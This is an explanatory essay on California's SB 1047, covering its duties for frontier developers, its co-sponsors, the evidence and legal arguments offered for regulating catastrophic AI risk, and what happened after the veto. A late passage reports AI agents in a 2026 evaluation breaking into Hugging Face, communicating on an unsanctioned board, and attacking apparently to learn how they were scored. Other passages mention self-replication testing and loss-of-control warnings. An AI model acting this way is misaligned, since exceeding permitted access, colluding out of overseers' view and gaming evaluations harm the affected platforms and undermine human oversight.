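# How Scott Wiener and the sponsors of California's SB 1047 argued that catastrophic AI risk was concrete enough to regulate

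## What SB 1047 would have required, and who was behind it

California's Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe and take precautions before releasing them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the bill's author, the California term for the legislator who carries a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were its co-sponsors, outside groups that helped draft the bill and argued for it. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

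Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop a model. Other state bills of the time mostly dealt with the outputs of AI systems, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. SB 1047's supporters wanted a law against harms that no AI model had yet caused. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) readily acknowledged that no model of the day could cause them.

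### From outline to veto

Wiener seems to have become interested in AI risk by talking with people in San Francisco who were already thinking about it. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave this account on the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* (2024) quotes a New York Times report that traced the idea to a series of "A.I. salons" Wiener attended in the city in 2023.

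In September 2023, Wiener published an outline as SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which legislators use to collect comments when it is too late in the year for a bill to move through the normal process. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2023) described most of what later went into SB 1047. Frontier AI companies would file plans showing which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs. They would be liable for foreseeable harm, cloud companies would have to identify their biggest customers, and the state would build a public computing cluster. Wiener said he was moving early because society had let social media spread before anyone evaluated the risks, and repeating that mistake with AI "would be far more costly".

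Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed an early version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The bill went through ten rounds of amendment, the most consequential in the Assembly. In June the Assembly's privacy committee made outside audits compulsory. In August, after advice from industry, Wiener removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for lying to the state. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

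Reports of the last two votes differ slightly on the counts but agree on the outcome. The figures here come from the official actions collected in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and match the European Audiovisual Observatory's. Wiener's press releases, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (2024) and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (2024), give 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, and some later accounts repeat those numbers.

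Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. One senator voted no in May, and nine did in August. Calvin, who worked on the bill, noticed that each round of concessions seemed to make the opposition louder. By the end, the opponents included Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several trade associations and prominent Democrats in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful", and that eight House members warned Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. The split crossed party lines, since Devon Mathis, a Republican, spoke for the bill on the Assembly floor.

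Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly objecting that it sorted models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and its final report of June 2025 became the basis for Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and built on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

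### Which models, and which harms

The bill imposed duties on anyone who trained a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. (Engineers count these operations, usually floating-point operations or FLOP, to measure how much computing went into a model.) A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible for the altered copy.

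Wiener explained the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations in a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for an April hearing. He said that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, and that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. Nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation without testing for them, he argued. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

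In the summer of 2024 the bill covered no known model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that it concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They also acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations might be wrong, since models trained with 10^25 might one day be capable of great harm and models trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless. For that reason the bill let the state's Government Operations Agency reset the operation counts from 2027, but not the dollar figures, which moved only with inflation. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore no longer have been covered once cheaper computing brought its cost below $100 million.

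The danger that the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", which the final text defined as any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
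- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Wiener explained the exclusion in his open letter by saying that people can already use a search engine to learn how to make a bomb, whereas help with designing a novel biological weapon would be new. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but told the Senate committee that the $500 million threshold was "remarkably high" and that a developer would struggle to judge in early testing whether a model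 could do that much damage.

### What a developer would have had to do

The first duties would have applied before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft or tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats", which are attackers with the skill and money to keep trying for months. It would also have needed the ability to shut the model down quickly. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, had feared having to build in a shutdown switch for copies running on other people's machines. The final text addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to training and to copies the developer controlled.

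The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The tests had to account for the possibility that someone would later modify the model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it, and senior staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The company would publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request. The bill left the choice of methods to developers. As the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains, they could decide for themselves how to achieve adequate security or a working shutdown.

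After training the model and before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This was the bill's only outright prohibition, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it applied.

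From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

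The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. It would have forbidden developers to stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for it. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The protections would have applied even if the model was too small to count as covered or the employer had broken no law.

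Only the Attorney General could sue a developer over its safety duties. Employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction, but members of the public could not sue under the bill. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or an injunction even if no harm had yet occurred. Wiener wrote that he had personally rejected harsher ideas, including a state licence for frontier models and automatic liability for any damage.

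### The co-sponsors and the drafting

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco led by Dan Hendrycks. The Action Fund emphasised catastrophe more than the other two groups did. Its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee began its argument with a one-sentence statement that the Center had organised in 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the veto, Calvin called Newsom's decision a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement that Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024).

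Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, spoke for young people, who would live longest with the results. Wiener's office quoted Revanur in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as saying that the bill would protect "our generation and future generations". In a more practical letter to the Senate committee, the group asked for rigorous testing before release, tight security, limits on any dangerous abilities found in testing, and monitoring after release.

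Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic-policy group, wrote to the same committee about market power instead. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to both cloud computing and large models, and can favour some customers over others. It wanted public price lists and a ban on price discrimination, which the spring versions of the bill contained. It also championed CalCompute, a public computing cluster where academics and startups could do work they could not otherwise afford. Teri Olle, its director, said that the bill could "prevent serious harm", but her statement after the Assembly vote was mostly about Big Tech's "unchecked power".

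Economic Security California Action got little of this. The final text has no pricing rules. For CalCompute, it provided only for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and even that depended on the Legislature funding it. The group still backed the bill to the end. Its support is evidence of a broad coalition, but weaker evidence that the coalition agreed about catastrophic risk.

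Who wrote what is harder to establish. Calvin said that Wiener published his outline first, then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation, and that the three groups put "technical meat on the bones". Calvin told another podcast in May 2024 that the sponsors gave technical advice but Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on the bill's contents. Critics did not believe this account. In a July 2024 article on the website Pirate Wires, Brandon Gorrell claimed that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name", as part of a wider complaint about Hendrycks's business interests. The article offers no drafts or correspondence to support this claim, and its main source on the drafting is Calvin.

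The September 2023 outline already had the computing threshold, the testing plans, the liability and the checks on cloud customers, so if Calvin has the order right, the main design was Wiener's before the co-sponsors joined. The Astral Codex Ten post, an account from the supporters' side that relies on anonymous sources, credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute. But the outline already included CalCompute by name, as an extension of a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either the group was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin implies, or the idea came from elsewhere. Whoever drafted the February text, legislative committees had rewritten much of it by August.

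Wiener told the AI community that his bill dealt only with "concrete and specific risks". The bill was specific in that it named weapons and gave a dollar figure, but defining a disaster precisely gives no reason to expect one. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee's staff responded by citing leading researchers' warnings. They had already quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote that rules which wait for concrete harms will almost certainly come too late. Even Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he insisted that any law rest on "empirical evidence and science". This left open what would make a harm that has not yet happened concrete enough to legislate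 against.

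## The warnings and test results offered as evidence of danger

Since no AI model had caused a catastrophe, Wiener and the co-sponsors had to argue from indirect evidence. They had a good deal of expert opinion, a few safety test results, and a forecast of what larger models might be able to do. A respected scientist's worry is a reason to look for a danger, but a test is needed to find out what a particular model can do, and even a good test doesn't establish what the next model will be able to do.

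### What the experts said

The best-known warning was the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety organised in 2023. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee listed some of its signers, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on machine learning, also signed. These people understood the technology as well as anyone, but they gave no probability or date and did not explain how extinction would happen. A person could sign and still think the danger was decades away, or that SB 1047 was the wrong response to it. Google opposed the bill even though Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the statement.

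Hinton and Bengio went further and endorsed the bill itself, in statements Senator Scott Wiener's office published when he introduced it. Hinton recalled that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the risks "very real" and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio wrote that AI systems "beyond a certain level of capability" could endanger democracies and public safety, and that developers should therefore test them. Neither cited a test result or said what level of capability was dangerous. Hinton's remark about past predictions is a fair argument for caution, but it is also a reason to distrust anyone's forecast, including his own.

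In the same release, Wiener's office cited "one recent survey" in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority and 73 percent expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The office did not name the survey, but the figures match those in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). That survey received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15 percent of those contacted. Respondents rated how much concern each of several scenarios deserved. The 73 percent figure was for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. That scenario is closer to the bill's subject than the office's paraphrase is.

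The survey is useful evidence that the worry extended well beyond a few famous scientists. It is weaker evidence about the danger, since people who build AI models are not usually experts on viruses or power grids, and those who worry most may have been more likely to reply. The respondents were also more concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, which SB 1047 did not address and which 86 percent rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern.

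### What the tests had found

Wiener told the Senate committee that safety tests by developers and independent auditors had found no "hazardous capabilities", the bill's early term for the ability to cause a critical harm. But he said current models showed "warning signs" that substantially larger ones might have such capabilities. He did not say which tests he meant or what the signs were.

In its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had written that testers now needed to check whether systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves without human help or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to". The warning was a year old when the committee met. METR first published it in March 2023, after finding that the versions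 of GPT-4 and Claude it tested did not seem able to replicate on their own. METR was no longer as confident that later models would fail too, which is a good reason to test them but falls well short of a finding that they would be dangerous.

The Center also pointed to new demonstrations of AI agents that wrote code and took hundreds of actions without human oversight. The letter's remaining examples were statements about AI rather than evidence of what it could do. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had warned that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown, and American and Chinese scientists had called for "red lines" in AI development.

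Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, testified in July before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he mentioned a test he had created with the company Scale AI, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but gave the committee no scores. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. A high score on this proxy shows that a model knows facts that would help someone make a weapon, but does not show that the model would enable that person to make one.

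METR's policy director, Chris Painter, took no position on the bill but attended two hearings to answer technical questions. At the first, in June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic dangers involved. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Painter replied that getting early evidence that a current model lacked a hazardous capability took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, at most a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. This was probably the most practical evidence the legislators received. If testing is that cheap, the danger does not have to be very likely for testing to be worthwhile. However, Painter said the methods were still emerging, and his estimate does not cover the bill's other costs.

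### The argument from computing power

In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener based his case for starting at 10^26 operations on the warning signs and on the steady rise of average performance with computing power. He argued that models trained with about 10^25 operations already showed the signs and that nobody could be sure about models ten times that size, so it was "prudent and reasonable" to test those before releasing them. But he conceded that performance on any individual task rises "with less predictability" than the average. That concession is important because the dangers in the bill depend on individual tasks, such as helping someone design a pathogen or breaking into the controls of a power station. A developer might be able to predict its next model's average performance well and still not know whether the model could do either.

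The argument fails as a prediction that danger begins at 10^26 operations, but it does better as an argument for testing. If developers could work out a model's dangerous abilities from the size of its training run, they would hardly need to test for them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection misread the bill when they wrote that it assumed models were "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", since Wiener had claimed only that nobody knew whether they were.

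If a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly above 10^26 operations, it can also appear below that level. The European Union had chosen 10^25 for its own threshold, as the Assembly staff pointed out. The staff also noted that OpenAI told its customers fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, which they estimated at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 65 million times as much text, or 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications that the staff thought roughly right. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the comparison suggests that computing power is a poor guide to what a model will do after someone has altered it.

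A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. At the April hearing, the committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, also worried that the measure would soon be out of date. Wiener replied that the bill would also cover models that used less computing but were as powerful as one trained with 10^26 operations (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). That clause addressed his concern more directly than the threshold did, but the committee's staff asked who would choose the benchmarks for comparing models. The final text of the bill omitted the clause.

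### Power grids instead of extinction

In public, the bill's advocates mostly talked about disasters that people could easily picture. In August 2024, on the Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier asked Wiener for his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI would destroy humanity or do something comparably bad (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). Wiener declined to give a number. "I'm not a doomer", he said, and gave the example of a model that helps someone shut down the power grid. He pointed out that criminals already try to shut down grids and banking systems, and called this "a very tangible thing that people can get their heads around".

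Wiener's allies also warned of specific disasters. Ari Kagan, testifying in June for Economic Security California Action, spoke of AI knocking out California's electric grid or causing another pandemic. Kagan acknowledged that current models posed neither risk but said the next generation might. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. In his view, it was enough to worry that hackers or foreign states might use AI to take down infrastructure, or that someone might use it to design a bioweapon.

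These examples made the harm concrete, but they did less to show that AI would cause it. The bill's advocates needed to show that a future model would make attacks on power grids much easier or more destructive, and the fact that people already attack them does not show that. Still, this narrower claim is much easier to defend than the claim about extinction. It requires only that AI become good at hacking or giving scientific advice and that some people misuse it, not that a model have aims of its own.

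The advocates did not always keep to the power-grid argument. Calvin's organisation had opened its case to the Senate committee with the extinction statement. The Assembly committee's staff began their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. Someone can consistently fear both extinction and blackouts, and the bill covered some harms from models acting on their own. But the extinction statement does little to support the power-grid argument, and it made the bill an easier target for critics who thought the whole subject was science fiction.

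In his most quoted claim about concreteness, Wiener told the privacy committee in June that the bill was concerned with "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk" of catastrophe. The CalMatters transcript shows that he was describing what developers should look for when they evaluate a model, not claiming that anyone had already found such a risk. Under the bill, companies would have had to produce much of the evidence that its critics wanted to see first.

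### The charge of speculation

Chamber of Progress, the trade group that accused the bill of forcing developers into "speculative fiction", also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the feared scenarios had "no basis in reality". The committee's staff answered by quoting the extinction statement, Hinton and Bengio. These quotations showed that serious people believed in the danger, but did little to explain what that belief was based on.

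Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks instead of "concrete risks of actual applications". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was little scientific evidence for the catastrophes in the bill. She thought it neglected demonstrated harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered this kind of objection on the Lawfare podcast by saying that the state could address both catastrophic risks and existing harms. He said that other bills before the Legislature dealt with discrimination and deepfakes, and that some of the people who told him to regulate uses of AI were opposing those bills too.

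Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered the most developed alternative. At the July hearing, Stoica objected that the bill relied on hypothetical risks and tests. Stoica argued that the state should first pay for research into how the models work and publish credible benchmarks. Companies would then compete to do well on them, and if they did not, the state could make testing compulsory. Stoica added that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether this meant waiting for a catastrophe, and Wiener said that a massive number of people had died by the time government regulated cars in the 1960s.

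The two sides disagreed about whether the first serious AI accident might cause mass casualties. If it might, regulators could not safely learn from accidents as they had with cars, where deaths came one crash at a time. The car comparison doesn't settle that question, and neither do Wiener's other examples, online privacy and social media. They show that legislators tend to act late, but not that this particular danger was real. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, observed that nobody had complained to her about the definition of critical harm. The opponents agreed that such harm would be dreadful but doubted that it was likely enough to justify the bill.

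Even the bill's supporters in the Legislature made modest claims about existing models. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who strongly favoured the bill, wrote that it was "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They offered no test or calculation to support this, so it is best read as an informed guess.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that Californians should not have to settle for a law that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing and where they were heading. Wiener replied that some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft SB 1047, and that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

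This was the same appeal to authority that the Senate staff had made, and Wiener could have given a better reply. His computing argument amounted to a crude trajectory analysis, and the bill would have required the tests needed for a better one. Newsom was right that the evidence did not justify the specific figure of 10^26, but it is harder to see why a state should need firm evidence of danger before it asks companies to look for it.

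### What has happened since

Newsom got his analysis in June 2025, when the working group he had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It found that, since its March draft, more evidence had emerged that AI contributes to the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as more evidence for concerns about losing control of AI systems. Some of this evidence came from the companies' own tests. OpenAI, for instance, had judged that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The group also accepted that governments can sometimes act before a harm occurs, just as people can predict the harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. On the general question of evidence, this brought the governor's own experts much closer to Wiener's position, though they did not endorse his bill.

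*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial, is the strongest later evidence against the biological part of the forecast. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, and help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of those tasks. A model that answers questions well may therefore be less help in the laboratory than its test scores suggest, which is a problem for any proxy test of weapons knowledge. The trial does not rule out a small effect, and it does not show how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

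Wiener's warnings about hacking have held up better. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Two months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had tested a new model, found a dangerous ability and held the model back, which is more or less the sequence Wiener wanted the law to require.

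In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it. In 2023, METR had been unsure whether the next models could act on their own in harmful ways. The break-in was an actual case of this, and it did not involve a human criminal, the kind of culprit Wiener had preferred to talk about.

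No publicly known event up to December 2026 has met the bill's definition of critical harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview as a precaution, and the novices in the laboratory trial were in a controlled study. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but there are no reports that it killed anyone or caused close to $500 million in damage. If the model behind it was large enough for the bill to cover, the break-in would more plausibly have counted as a safety incident that OpenAI had to report.

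## The legal argument: "reasonable care" and the answers to critics

Senator Scott Wiener and the co-sponsors also made a legal argument, which depended less on test results. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", a rule that staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee cited in their analysis of SB 1047. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise relied on the idea that everyone already has to take reasonable care, and that anyone who doesn't may have to pay for the foreseeable harm that follows. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered overnight, for example, can be at fault for an injury even if nobody has fallen into it before. On this view, the Legislature only had to spell out what an existing duty required of companies that build very large AI models, without proving that a catastrophe was coming.

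### How much proof reasonable care requires

The summary defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and an unreasonable risk as one that such a person would not find reasonable. These definitions leave judges and juries to decide most of what counts as reasonable, by weighing the danger against the difficulty of preventing it.

The American judge Learned Hand put that weighing into a formula in 1947. A person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

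B < P × L

Suppose a developer can test a model for $5 million, and the test would reliably prevent a disaster costing $500 million. Skipping the test is careless if the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent. If the test would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 2 percent. For a disaster that killed thousands of people, a much smaller chance would be enough to make skipping the test careless.

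The law can require precautions against harm that will probably never happen. But there must still be some basis for estimating the probability, and negligence law holds people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. Critics who called an AI catastrophe speculative could make the same objection in legal terms by calling it unforeseeable. Under the reasonable care argument, Wiener needed less evidence, but he still needed some.

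The sponsors also had to explain when a developer would be responsible for what someone else did with its model. According to their summary, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Under that test, the developer would not be responsible if a terrorist could have carried out the same attack anyway. The California Legislature's final text is less clear, because it covers harms that a model "materially enabled" without defining the phrase. A model that saved a competent chemist six months of work on a nerve agent might have materially enabled the attack even if the chemist would eventually have succeeded without it.

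The exclusion for public information served a similar purpose. The version of the bill that reached the Assembly covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the same harm could be caused just as easily with a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to information, and in August Wiener narrowed it again, to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon. The harm would count even if every paper were public, because an ordinary person could not have combined them.

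### From excluding the possibility to taking care

The duty of reasonable care was a later addition to SB 1047. In the March 2024 version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to having one. If it could, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and test again after training.

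By June the bill called this escape route the "limited duty exemption", and a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe to qualify. The Assembly privacy committee then removed the exemption, so developers had the same duties for every covered model. The safety protocol still had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. In August Wiener replaced that standard with "reasonable care".

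A hypothetical case shows how much these changes mattered. A developer spends just over $100 million on computing to train a model. Its testers spend six weeks trying to get the model to help design a pathogen, and they fail every time. But they can't rule out that a more skilled user would succeed, or that further training could bring out the ability.

Under the March wording, the developer probably could not rule out the possibility. It could still release the model, with safeguards and yearly certifications, unless an unreasonable risk remained. Under the wording that reached the Assembly, the same tests might have been enough for an exemption, because the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A clean but inconclusive result would have freed the developer from most of its duties, which was a good reason to abolish the exemption. After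 June, the developer would have kept those duties and been accountable for an assurance about how the model would turn out.

Under the August wording, a court would have considered four aspects of the company's conduct: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The developer in the example would probably have passed. Even if a terrorist later used the model, the company could have defended itself by showing that it had tested carefully. If it had skipped a test that its competitors ran, and people died as a result, the Attorney General could have sought the maximum fine for a first violation, about $10 million. That is 2 percent of the $500 million threshold for a critical harm, so a company would have had more to fear from damages than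 from the fine.

Calvin explained the August change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care was easier for a developer to defend in court and more familiar to judges, though they had no body of cases on what a careful AI company does. Comparing companies would have helped only if some of them were careful. The bill offered a little protection against an industry that was careless as a whole, because none of its four considerations was conclusive.

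Much of this came from Anthropic, which wrote to Wiener in July 2024 offering to support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to step in mainly after a disaster, and wanted courts to treat the quality of a company's safety plan as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care. It also asked Wiener to drop the proposed regulator. He did, and he added the four considerations, but he left the state more power to act early than Anthropic had asked for. The amendments limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction before either occurred. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* therefore overstated the change when it reported that the company had persuaded the state to remove language about legal action by the Attorney General.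 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

### The catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the early standard was impossible to meet. A developer had to decide that a model was safe before training it, the Chamber said, but could only know whether it was safe by testing it after training. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

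Wiener answered that nobody had to prove a negative. The Senate committee's staff explained that the bill required developers to determine *whether* they could declare a model safe, and that a developer that answered "no" could go ahead with training once it had put the protections in place. The staff expected most developers to answer "no". Their reading fits the text better than the Chamber's does. However, the March version also barred developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained, which was an odd requirement because the model would not yet exist.

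The Assembly committee's staff were more sympathetic. They quoted the Chamber at length, agreed that the exemption put developers in "an impossible position", and removed both it and the instruction about not beginning training. After June the catch-22 was gone, but part of the worry behind it remained, because a model that passes every test might still do something dangerous that nobody thought to test for. Reasonable care dealt with that problem better than either earlier standard, since it requires only a sensible search for dangers.

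### Wiener against Y Combinator and a16z

The angriest legal argument over SB 1047 came in the summer of 2024, after Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had warned founders that the bill threatened them. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August in the firm's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

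Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, writing that perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, which excludes honest mistakes and wrong predictions. Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct" but objected that executives would have to swear to judgments about the size of hypothetical disasters. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable, which would make the certificates useless. That was a reasonable point about how companies behave, but Wiener was right about the law and had good grounds to defend the provision. He nonetheless gave it up in the August amendments, which removed the penalty of perjury.

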